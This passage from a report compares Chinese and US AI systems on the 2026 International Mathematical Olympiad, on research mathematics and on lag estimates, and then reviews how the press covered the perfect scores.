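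To check a proof, AutoFyn tries to refute parts of it. If the proof claims a bound, the system searches small and extreme cases for a counterexample. If the proof contains a calculation, the system checks it with a symbolic algebra program. Finding no fault does not show that the proof is correct. On Problem 3, such a search could in principle find the five-piece stick on which Chen's tempting procedure fails. That would show the proof was wrong, but the model would still have to find a better strategy for Xiang.

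That may be why AutoFyn helped so much on the other problems but not on Problem 3, which GLM 5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 failed to solve in any run. With AutoFyn, GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0, Opus 4.8 from 28.0 to 34.7, and Sonnet 5 from 23.3 to 29.7. If they earned no points on Problem 3, the most they could score was 35, so Opus 4.8 with AutoFyn was almost perfect on the other five problems, and GLM 5.2 was not far behind.

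GLM 5.2, the Chinese model, started below Sonnet 5 and finished above it. With three runs per model in each harness, a difference of two or three points means little, but GLM 5.2's gain of 11.3 points is large. Its starting score also looks reliable, because Cline used different graders and they gave the same model 21.

AutoFyn's developers stood to benefit from a large gain, and they acknowledge that their test does not isolate what caused it. The harnesses differed in running time, tools, access to stored information and the number of agents. Some of the 11.3 points may come from letting the model work longer.

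### How far a small model can get

MAGENTA pushes this approach further, with a model of only 7 billion parameters called K2-Horizon-7B. The authors come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and three British universities. Their system starts from the problem in ordinary language and divides the work as follows:

1. K2-Horizon-7B works out a solution in prose.
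2. Another model translates the problem and the proposed answer into a Lean statement.
3. A judge rejects the translation if it drops a condition, changes a number or makes the problem trivial.
4. A specialised prover writes the Lean proof, using the prose solution as its plan.
5. If Lean rejects the proof, the judge decides whether the mathematics or the Lean code is at fault. K2-Horizon-7B rethinks a mathematical error, while the prover repairs faulty code.

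The system solved all six problems. The small model needed an average of 5.7 corrections to its mathematics per problem, not counting code repairs. Its independent attempts solved one problem, which is the best evidence that feedback does more than give the model extra chances to get lucky. A precise error message can lead the model to an argument that it would hardly ever produce in independent attempts, which all start from the same tendencies.

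The 7-billion-parameter model relies on three other models, so its results don't show that it can win the Olympiad by itself. The translator has 32 billion parameters, the judge is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion, and the prover is Leanstral-1.5, from the French company Mistral. These models may supply much of the mathematics, particularly the prover, which has to fill every gap in the small model's plan.

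The written explanations are also weaker than the Lean proofs. Leang and colleagues found that they did not always match what the system had formally proved, so they added a 375-billion-parameter model to identify incomplete arguments. The explanations improved, but an Olympiad grader would mark them rather than the Lean proofs, and could well give them less than the full 42 points.

Lean also does not guarantee that the system proved the right theorems, because the system translated the problems into Lean itself. Without the judge that checks these translations, the system returned Lean proofs for 11 of the 30 problems on AIME 2026, a US contest with numerical answers, and five of the 11 had wrong answers. With the judge, it returned 19, all with the right answer. Wrong answers are easy to spot on the AIME because the correct ones are known. An Olympiad problem that asks only for a proof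 has no numerical answer to check, so an unfaithful translation could go unnoticed.

Three much stronger models failed on Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs, nine in their providers' own agents and nine in AutoFyn, so it is surprising that this system solved it. A mathematician should check that its Lean statement of the problem matches the original before anyone relies on the result.

### What remains of the gap

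In the table, Das's and Cline's figures are points. The AutoFyn column gives points scored in the developer's own agent and then in AutoFyn. The HOA column gives the number of problems solved in Codex and then in HOA. A dash means the model was not in the test or has no known result.

| Model | Country | Das | Cline | *AutoFyn Technical Report* | *Humanize Olympiad Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
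| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 42 | 42 | 40.0 → 42.0 | 6 → 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | US | 42 | 41 | 42.0 → 42.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | – | – | 28.0 → 34.7 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | US | – | – | 23.3 → 29.7 | – |
| Kimi K3 | China | 42 | 35 | – | 4 → 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | – | 30 | – | 4 → 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | – | 30 | – | – |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | China | – | 30 | – | – |
| GLM 5.2 | China | – | 21 | 20.7 → 32.0 | – |
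| GLM-5.3 | China | – | – | – | 2 → 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | China | – | 16 | – | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 scored at least 40 in every test they took, regardless of harness or marker. No Chinese model has done so. Kimi K3 comes closest, but it is about two problems behind in a simple setting. The other Chinese models are further back, as are the US models Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which also failed on Problem 3. The main gap is therefore between a few leading models and the rest, and Kimi K3 was the only Chinese general-purpose model near the leading group in these tests.

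The Chinese models' price advantage is less consistent than Cline's headline suggests. Among the strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Kimi K3, which cost about one and a half times as much in both Das's test and Cline's. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about a twenty-seventh as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who needs routine proofs could run it many times for less than the price of a single GPT-5.6 Sol run, but extra runs would not necessarily solve Problem 2, 3 or 6. Cline's prices also cover only each model's best run and leave out the unsuccessful ones.

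The gap in time is wider, though this comparison relies only on Das's figures. Kimi K3 took 4.6 times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as long as Fable 5 to reach the same score. Some of the extra time may be due to slow servers rather than longer reasoning.

A good harness closes much of the gap in points, but not for every model. GLM 5.2 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 19.3 points when each ran in its developer's agent, and by 10 points when both ran in AutoFyn. In HOA, Kimi K3 eliminated its two-problem deficit and GLM-5.3 reduced its deficit from four problems to two, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did not reduce its deficit.

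The maximum score also makes models that catch up look closer to the leaders than they may be. GPT-5.6 Sol could gain at most two points from AutoFyn and nothing from HOA, so these six problems cannot show how much a harness would improve its performance on harder ones. Models that reach the same score may still need very different amounts of work. On AIME 2026, MAGENTA reached full marks with both K2-Horizon-7B and the 375-billion-parameter model in the same family, but the small model needed an average of five rounds of correction, while the large one needed two.

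These results make Xiaohongshu's perfect score more remarkable. The company's dots3-note preview is about the same size as DeepSeek V4 Flash and uses slightly more of its parameters at a time. If the contest branch was no larger than the preview, it solved all six problems at a size where DeepSeek's model solved only three outright. Further training on proofs, a very effective harness or both must then account for the difference.

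## Results in research mathematics and on wider tests

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 have each scored 42 on the 2026 problems at least once, so rerunning the exam would do little to distinguish them. Research problems and broader benchmarks can still distinguish them. Chinese models trail the US leaders by several months on most of these, and the gap in research mathematics looks larger than the gap in Olympiad scores.

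### How much an expected result teaches

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that the scores of 35 that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had just announced revealed little about what AI could do. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, relied on Evan Chen's difficulty ratings for Olympiad problems, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal".

The five problems the two systems solved were rated 25 or less for difficulty. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The sixth problem was rated 50, and no system found even the right answer. The exam therefore had no problems in the range of difficulty that would have shown a new ability. Epoch did credit the systems with being more reliable, because each had only one submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

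The 2026 exam suited this purpose better because Problems 3 and 6 were hard but within reach of strong students, and some of the AI models did better than others on Problem 3.

By July 2026, however, a perfect score from a US laboratory would have surprised few people who followed the field. On 14 July, Howlett (2026) reported in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks. A model that can prove this should usually be able to solve six problems set for school students. Epoch's argument therefore applies to Anthropic's score of 42 at least as well as to the 2025 scores.

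Expectations of Chinese developers were lower because, a month earlier, MaxProof had only matched the leading US scores of 2025. The perfect scores from Huawei and Xiaohongshu were therefore more informative about Chinese developers than about the frontier.

The perfect scores are much better evidence against a long lag than against a short one. Suppose a system level with the US leaders would have a 90% chance of scoring 42, and a system a year behind would have a 10% chance. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely before the contest, a score of 42 would raise the chance that the system was level from 50% to 90%. If the alternative were instead a system four months behind, with a 70% chance of scoring 42, the same result would raise the chance of being level only from 50% to 56%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why detecting a lag of a few months requires harder tests.

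### Research results from US laboratories

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists the AI results in mathematics that attracted the most attention in 2026. Every major result on the list from May onwards involved OpenAI's or Anthropic's models or staff. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, warns that the notes represent a personal perspective. The list leaves out the most important known Chinese result, which the table adds along with three US results from October.

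| Month in 2026 | Result | AI system | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | US |
| July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | US |
| August | Solutions to ten open problems | Astra (OpenAI) | US |
| August | Complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | Internal version of Claude (Anthropic) | US |
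| September | Proof of the Ghys conjecture in three complex dimensions | Intern-S2 (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | China |
| September | Blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with a force term | OpenAI agents | US |
| October | Refutation of the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses | Internal Anthropic model | US |
| October | Proof of the local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI model | US |
| October | Proof of the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem | OpenAI model | US |
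| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude (Anthropic) | US |

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note.

The October results cover different subjects. The 3SUM hypothesis concerns how fast a computer can determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the time must grow essentially as n². *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens the model's proof, reducing the exponent to 1.9992. The practical gain is negligible, but many other results in computer science depend on the assumption. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*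 (2026) presents the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof establishes that a theory of the carriers of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined, which is half of a problem with a million-dollar prize.

Some of the other results are less impressive than their names suggest. According to Liu, experts care mostly about the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, which is still open. The September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, allows an outside force, so it is not the version that carries a prize. Liu considers it much easier and less interesting.

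Counts of solved problems can mislead even more. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of these problems had appeared on the 2012 test to select China's Olympiad team. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. About half were unverified at release, and within days the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. A fair comparison between countries should therefore give more weight to which problems a system solved than to how many.

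Even on that basis, the US lead is large. No known result from a Chinese system matches the Riemann hypothesis, and US systems produced important results in number theory, geometry, analysis and computer science within a few months.

### The Ghys conjecture

The best Chinese result is still substantial. In September, *Codimension-one holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphisms* (Zhang, 2026) proved a case of a conjecture that the French mathematician Étienne Ghys made in 1995. Zhang used an internal version of Intern-S2, a scientific model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

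The conjecture concerns systems that stretch space in some directions and squeeze it in others. A simple example uses a square whose opposite edges are glued together to form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A map moves each point (x, y) to (2x + y, x + y), dropping the whole-number part of each coordinate. Each step stretches distances by a factor of about 2.62 in one direction and shrinks them to about 0.38 of their length in another. Two points that start close together can soon be far apart, so the system is chaotic, although two short formulas describe it completely.

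Ghys conjectured that every system of this kind on a compact complex space is algebraic in this sense. A suitable change of coordinates would turn any such system, even one described in complicated coordinates, into a simple map on a torus or one of a few related spaces. Ghys proved the conjecture for two complex dimensions.

Zhang proved it in every dimension for systems where either the stretching or the squeezing takes place along just one complex dimension. This covers all three-dimensional cases, because the two sets of directions have three dimensions between them and each has at least one. The proof has three main steps:

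1. The space has the shape of a torus, and a continuous change of coordinates turns the system into a simple map on it. Ghys had needed an extra assumption for this step, which Zhang removed.
2. The stretching and squeezing directions both vary smoothly in the strict sense that complex analysis requires.
3. The space is therefore a standard complex torus, and the change of coordinates also meets that strict requirement. This needs proof because, from three dimensions up, a space can have the shape of a torus but a different complex structure.

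The general conjecture is still open in four or more dimensions, where two directions can stretch while two others contract. Zhang gives examples of this case in which the conclusions of the first two steps are false, so proving the full conjecture would need new ideas.

The mathematicians did much of the work. 刘 (2026) reports in *国产大模型攻克世界级数学难题，AI正在改写数学研究* that Xu Disheng, a professor at Great Bay University, had worked on the three-dimensional problem with the Fields medallist Artur Avila without finding a workable approach. Xu also advised the laboratory on training data and tests for Intern-S2. Zhang, a former student of Xu's, had been stuck on several key points since starting a doctorate. The model's first report ran to 400 pages and mixed useful ideas with dead ends. The mathematicians picked out the promising parts and had the model continue working seven times, and its map of connected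 questions grew from 15 to 389 over those rounds.

A team at Peking University then checked the main theorems in Lean, so the result is as secure as the computer-checked US ones. However, Ghys's problem is much less famous than the Riemann hypothesis.

赵 (2026), in *国内学者使用国产大模型攻克世界级数学难题*, describes the result as the first time Chinese scientists had solved a world-class mathematical problem with a Chinese model. If that is right, it came about four months after OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. That gap is only a rough measure of how far Chinese developers lag, because it also depends on when each laboratory took up such problems and how much its mathematicians helped.

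Zhao also reports that Xie Junyi, a mathematician at Peking University, had tried the problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 and failed to find a proof. This suggests that the problem was not easy for the best US models. But it is not known how long Xie tried, and Intern-S2 had months of guidance from two specialists, so Xie's attempt is not evidence that Intern-S2 is the stronger model.

### How much of the difference is effort

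US companies have also tried many more problems. Howlett says OpenAI and its competitors are investing heavily in pure mathematics to measure their models' reasoning. According to Liu, the 722 manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems. No Chinese developer is known to have attempted anything on that scale.

Google DeepMind has published success rates that show how much the number of attempts matters. 张 (2026), in *挑战厄多斯难题，批量解决44个开放数学猜想*, reports that its AlphaProof Nexus system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, and 44 of 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. An equally good system that tried only 20 Erdős problems of similar difficulty would have about a 40% chance of solving at least one. Its count of solved Erdős problems would probably be zero, compared with nine for AlphaProof Nexus, even though the systems were equally good.

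A simple version of AlphaProof Nexus, which relied mainly on a commercial language model and Lean, solved the same nine problems but needed more computing power for the harder ones. A Chinese developer with a strong enough general model could therefore build something similar. The lack of comparable published results could mean that Chinese models are not yet good enough, that their developers have other priorities, or that nobody has reported the attempts.

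Mathematicians' choices suggest that the models themselves are part of the explanation. *The strong cylinder conjecture and Rédei's factorization conjecture in three dimensions* (2026), by Haihua Deng, Weicong Li and others, received Chinese state research funding, but its authors used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help develop the proofs and write them in Lean. They could presumably have used a Chinese model more easily, though one paper cannot show how common this choice is.

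Liu's research agents also run on OpenAI models. One of them, Pharos, took 20 hours to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, an already settled problem in algebraic geometry, without human help. GPT-6 Astra alone had failed to find such a proof, even with expert guidance. A good harness therefore matters in research as well as at the Olympiad. Liu's collaborators include Bin Dong, a leader of the Peking University team that checked the Ghys proof, so researchers in China can help build a harness around a US model.

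### Tests with research-level problems

Fixed tests avoid some of these difficulties because every entrant attempts the same problems, but few of these tests have scores for developers from both countries.

First Proof is the test closest to real research. For its first batch, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten problems from their own unpublished work. According to Liu, experts judged that about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model were correct. Most assessors accepted six solutions from Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had suggested which strategies to retry and had chosen the best of several attempts on some problems.

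The organisers tightened the rules for the second batch and admitted only publicly available models. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that only OpenAI and three academic groups, from the US, Switzerland and Denmark, agreed to the conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of the ten problems essentially right. A harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which let the same model query Claude and Gemini when it was stuck, got six or seven. Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000.

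No Chinese developer took part in the test. Several had open-weight models that would have met the requirement for public availability, so they probably stayed out because of the other conditions, a lack of interest or a lack of contact with the organisers. Anthropic did not enter either, although it helped pay for the test.

FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, does allow a comparison. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* cites data from Epoch AI that put Kimi K3 at about 39% on Tier 4, the hardest part. In July, scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on Epoch's early results. By this measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was more than seven months behind in advanced mathematics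 in the same month that it scored 42 on the Olympiad problems.

The two results are compatible, because FrontierMath covers mathematics that most Olympiad contestants have never studied. A model can excel at building ingenious arguments from elementary facts and still lack the specialised knowledge needed for research.

Chinese systems built for Lean have also progressed beyond contests. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 80% of the statements in FATE-H, a test at the level of graduate courses, and 33% in the doctoral-level FATE-X. These are respectable scores for a 2025 system, but without US scores on the same tests they are little help in measuring the lag.

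### Estimates of the lag in months

Several groups have estimated how far Chinese models trail US ones across all subjects. Most measure the gap by how long ago the best US model was as good as the best Chinese model is now.

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from the statistics of school testing, where some questions are harder than others and not every student answers the same ones. In its standard form, the model's expected score on a benchmark is:

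score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50% on it. The slope a measures how quickly scores rise with capability. A statistical program finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

The formula also shows why models with different capabilities can get similar scores on an easy test. The table uses a slope of 0.2 to compare two imaginary models whose capabilities are 10 points apart.

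| Benchmark | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (difficulty equal to the weaker model's capability) | 50% | 88% |
| Easy (difficulty 20 points lower) | 98.2% | 99.8% |

The models' scores differ by 38 percentage points on the hard benchmark and by less than 2 on the easy one. The 2026 Olympiad problems are now an easy benchmark for the strongest models.

Epoch AI found that a US model has led the index continuously since 2023, while Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a similar estimate from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which in April 2026 placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including mathematics,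 and two of the benchmarks used tasks that developers could not have seen in advance.

Kimi K3, which appeared on 16 July, shortened the lag. The table gives the main estimates.

| Estimate by | Date | Chinese models | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best at each date | ECI | 7 on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks | About 8 |
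| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The last two rows cover the same model in the same week, so the difference between them comes from the choice of index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gives 58% of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short programming problems, where Kimi K3 is strongest. The ECI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores instead of assigning weights by hand. scaling01 considers the ECI the better guide to general ability and the Artificial Analysis index the better guide to everyday usefulness. The ECI is more relevant for a comparison with results in mathematics.

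The figures are less precise than they look. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2. OpenAI's models had been gaining about 14 points a year and Anthropic's about 25, so the uncertainty in the score alone equals roughly two to four months of progress. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi used judgment instead, estimating the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

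The same lag also matters more when progress is faster. Four months behind is about 5 points when models improve by 14 points a year, and about 8 when they improve by 25. Epoch AI found a gap of that size between the best open-weight and closed models in 2026, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A forecast by scaling01 gives a longer lag. If earlier trends continued, a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced that model in April 2026. The forecast assumes that Chinese progress will not speed up, but Kimi K3 may be a sign that it already has.

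Other sources report the gap in scores instead of months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. A small gap in scores can still mean a large difference in the number of mistakes. If one model scores 97% and another 94%, the second scores about 3% lower but makes twice as many mistakes.

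Some analysts, including Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued after Kimi K3 appeared that China has caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The evidence for this is good in some kinds of work. Kimi K3 led every US model in a ranking of front-end code, which produces the part of a website users see, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 in a broad ranking of text answers while costing 40% less. But both rankings depend on which answers people prefer, which is a poor test of whether a long proof is correct.

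Later estimates differ. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a September report from Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind and described them as far cheaper. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. A reasonable summary for the second half of 2026 is a lag of four to eight months, longer in advanced mathematics and shorter in some kinds of programming.

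All these estimates cover only released models. Huawei has not released its contest system, and Xiaohongshu's two larger dots3 models might do better than the one it entered. US laboratories also have strong unreleased models, including several that produced the research results of 2026. The gap between the two countries' unreleased models could therefore be smaller or larger than the gap between their released ones.

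### The scores of dots3-note preview

Xiaohongshu's released model provides a little more evidence about the company. Van Weelie lists the scores that dots studio reported for dots3-note preview and its competitors. The last column adds the scores for Claude Opus 5 that were verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

| Benchmark | dots3-note preview | Competitors, as reported by dots studio | Claude Opus 5, verified |
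|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 81.4 | Claude Opus 4.8: 72.1; Kimi K3: 60.4 | 90.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar game-like environments) | 6.9 | Claude Opus 4.8: 1.5; GPT-5.5: 0.4 | 30.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 80.4 | Claude Opus 4.8: 62.2 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 75.1 | Kimi K3: 88.3; GLM 5.2: 81 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 61 | Claude Opus 4.8: 69.2 | – |
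| Toolathlon Verified (tool use) | 55.6 | Kimi K3: 76.5 | – |

The preview does well on abstract puzzles, especially for a model one-tenth the size of Kimi K3, but less well on practical programming and tool use. These results are consistent with a laboratory that could build a strong Olympiad system without having the best general model.

dots studio chose competitors that flatter the preview. Its table includes Claude Opus 4.8 but not Claude Opus 5, which came out three weeks before the preview and scored more than four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. Van Weelie also found an unexplained asterisk beside about half of the competitors' scores.

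The preview's own ARC-AGI-3 score is 6.9. The 31.5% reported for TEMPO seems to conflict with this, but it is only a relative improvement. No independently verified score is known for the preview on either ARC-AGI test. None of the benchmarks in the table involves written proofs.

### Computing power as an explanation

US companies have far more money and chips than Chinese ones. Private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts think US laboratories use plentiful NVIDIA chips to get the best possible performance, while Chinese firms aim for efficiency and may give up some performance. Ahmed links the risk of a longer lag to US export controls on advanced chips and the immaturity of Chinese alternatives.

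A cheap open-weight model lets a university or small company run its own experiments, and a Chinese laboratory that serves such users well may not mind being a few months behind. But CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the comparable US model, GPT-5.4 mini, on only five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

A shortage of chips would be a much smaller handicap at the Olympiad than in research. NVIDIA's contest entry needed about 500 chips for nine hours, which many large Chinese companies could afford. For the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working for about a hundred years, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model* (2026).

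Most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts needed much less computing. 新智元's *数学大爆炸！OpenAI 一夜攻克722个数学难题* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for most of the problems. If so, the main advantage was the model itself rather than the computing used to search for each proof. Chips still matter because training the model and running experiments take a great deal of computing, but data and skilled researchers matter too.

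Chinese developers can also reduce the lag by learning from US models, for example by training on the models' answers, which researchers call distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from domestic chips, talent and data and a part that depends on the US, through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. They single out distillation because its effect may be large and US companies could do more to prevent it.

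scaling01 found that Chinese scores had risen faster than US ones since the autumn of 2025 and suggested distillation as one cause. Other explanations fit equally well, including that it is easier to use an approach others have already found. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. Distillation would help less with the hardest research problems, because the strongest US models behind many of the 2026 results were internal and outsiders could not query them.

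## How the press and other AI developers received the results

News of the perfect scores reached many countries through a single report by the news agency AFP on 23 July. The report named both Huawei and Xiaohongshu and mentioned near the end that US models had also scored 42. Chinese outlets began covering the story two days earlier, usually writing about only one of the companies. Readers therefore got very different impressions of how China and the US compared, and commentators reached conflicting conclusions.

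### How the AFP report spread

AFP's report opened by saying that a perfect result "used to be the preserve of a handful of bright young minds", a line that makes copies of the report easy to recognise in any language. English versions ran in The Standard in Hong Kong, on GMA Network in the Philippines, on NDTV in India as *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, and in The Standard in Kenya as *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*.

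Translations followed within hours. Lecourrier.vn published *Pour la première fois, des IA obtiennent 100% au plus prestigieux concours* (2026) for French speakers in Vietnam at 4 p.m. Hanoi time. Less than an hour later, Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT, ran *Dirbtinis intelektas pasiekė 100 proc. rezultatą prestižinėje matematikos olimpiadoje* (2026) in its education section. Two Paraguayan newspapers carried the story in Spanish, ABC Color as *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) and La Nación as *La IA obtuvo por primera vez la máxima calificación* (2026). The daily Naya Diganta carried it in Bengali. Al Bayan in the United Arab Emirates and the Ukrainian site 24 Kanal published accounts of their own that afternoon.

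None of these headlines mentions China, and much of the foreign press treated the developers' nationality as a detail. Most of the headlines present the result as AI catching up with people, and 24 Kanal called it a "mathematical triumph of the machines". La Nación illustrated its story with a photograph of humanoid robots at a Shanghai trade fair, although both contest entrants were software.

It is unclear how much attention the largest newspapers in the US and western Europe paid to the scores.

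The last three paragraphs of the AFP report contain the details that matter most for comparing the two countries. They cover the investor Deedy Das, whose own test gave perfect scores to US models and to China's Kimi K3. NDTV and the Hong Kong paper kept these paragraphs, but the Portuguese version in Brazil, Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026), does not have them. It also lacks Xiaohongshu's statement that the rules banned human intervention and that the Olympiad's organisers graded the solutions, though it keeps the company's reference to an official judging process.

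The Brazilian article still ends with the initials that AFP's editors add to a story, so the agency may well have made the cuts itself. Brazilian readers learned that Google and OpenAI had fallen short of a perfect score in 2025 and that two Chinese companies had achieved one in 2026. Without the US results from July 2026, they would naturally conclude that China had moved ahead.

### Chinese outlets and the South China Morning Post

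Huawei's announcement, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁*, appeared at 22:33 on 21 July in the home-appliance section of the portal China.com (中华网), above a warning not to base trades on it. Less than fifteen hours later, the portal's news section published *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金 创新解法惊艳全场* (2026), which credits Xiaohongshu with the first official gold for a Chinese model and does not mention Huawei.

The second article condenses a longer one by QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, which had appeared that morning as 网易's *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026). QbitAI's writer was openly astonished that the company behind a lifestyle app had earned a perfect score. The article calls Xiaohongshu's model the second in the world to reach gold under official grading, after Google's Gemini, and notes that Gemini solved only five of the six problems.

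QbitAI explained the grading better than most outlets. It reported that the companies submitted their answers as PDF files. Xiaohongshu's model read the problems in English, staff only kept the system running, and IMO graders from several countries marked the proofs.

On the same day, 钟 took the opposite approach to QbitAI and covered only Huawei. 钟 wrote that other companies' models had made notable progress at the Olympiad, but that Huawei was the first to reach full marks. That evening, Richard Chen reported Xiaohongshu's result in the South China Morning Post under a headline about the "world's first" AI model with a perfect score. He compared the result with the 35 points that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had earned in 2025. On 3 August, 新浪科技 still described Xiaohongshu's result in a headline as the first official perfect gold for AI.

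Each of these articles probably relies on material from the company it covers, which would explain why they differ on who won. Portals then repeated reports from a few specialised publications, much as newspapers abroad repeated AFP's.

### Ten articles compared

Three later articles complete the sample. *Chinese artificial intelligence conquers the mathematics Olympics* (O'Sullivan, 2026) contains the plainest claim that China has overtaken the West. It appeared on 24 July on IrishDentist, an Irish general news website, and seems to be a translation from Italian, since its picture description is still in Italian. *小红书开源自研大模型dots3-note* (杨, 2026) and an article from 凤凰网 both cover the model that Xiaohongshu released in August.

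In the table, a dash means that the headline and opening paragraphs contain nothing on the point.

| Article | Main claim of the headline | Companies credited | US scores given | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* | First agent in the world with full marks | Huawei | – | The IMO, whose president it quotes |
| 网易 | Xiaohongshu's model wins gold with full marks | Xiaohongshu | Google's five problems in 2025 | IMO graders from several countries |
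| 中华网 | Full marks with an innovative solution | Xiaohongshu | Google's five problems in 2025 | The IMO |
| 钟 | First AI agent with full marks | Huawei | – | – |
| Richard Chen | World's first AI model with a perfect score | Xiaohongshu | 35 points in 2025 | – |
| NDTV (AFP) | AI solves a very hard school test perfectly | Both | 42 points in 2026, in Das's test | IMO organisers |
| Estado de Minas (AFP) | AI catches up with humans | Both | Gold level in 2025 | An official IMO process |
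| O'Sullivan | Chinese AI conquers the Olympiad | Both | 35 points in 2025 | – |
| 杨 | Xiaohongshu releases the model that won gold | Xiaohongshu | – | "Official" certification |
| 凤凰网 | World's first full-score AI turns to everyday tasks | Xiaohongshu | – | The IMO |

The sample is small and not random, so the proportions mean little, but it shows how easily readers could compare results from different years. O'Sullivan, Estado de Minas and Richard Chen all compared Chinese scores from 2026 with US results from 2025, although US developers had also kept improving their models in the meantime.

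### Errors in the coverage

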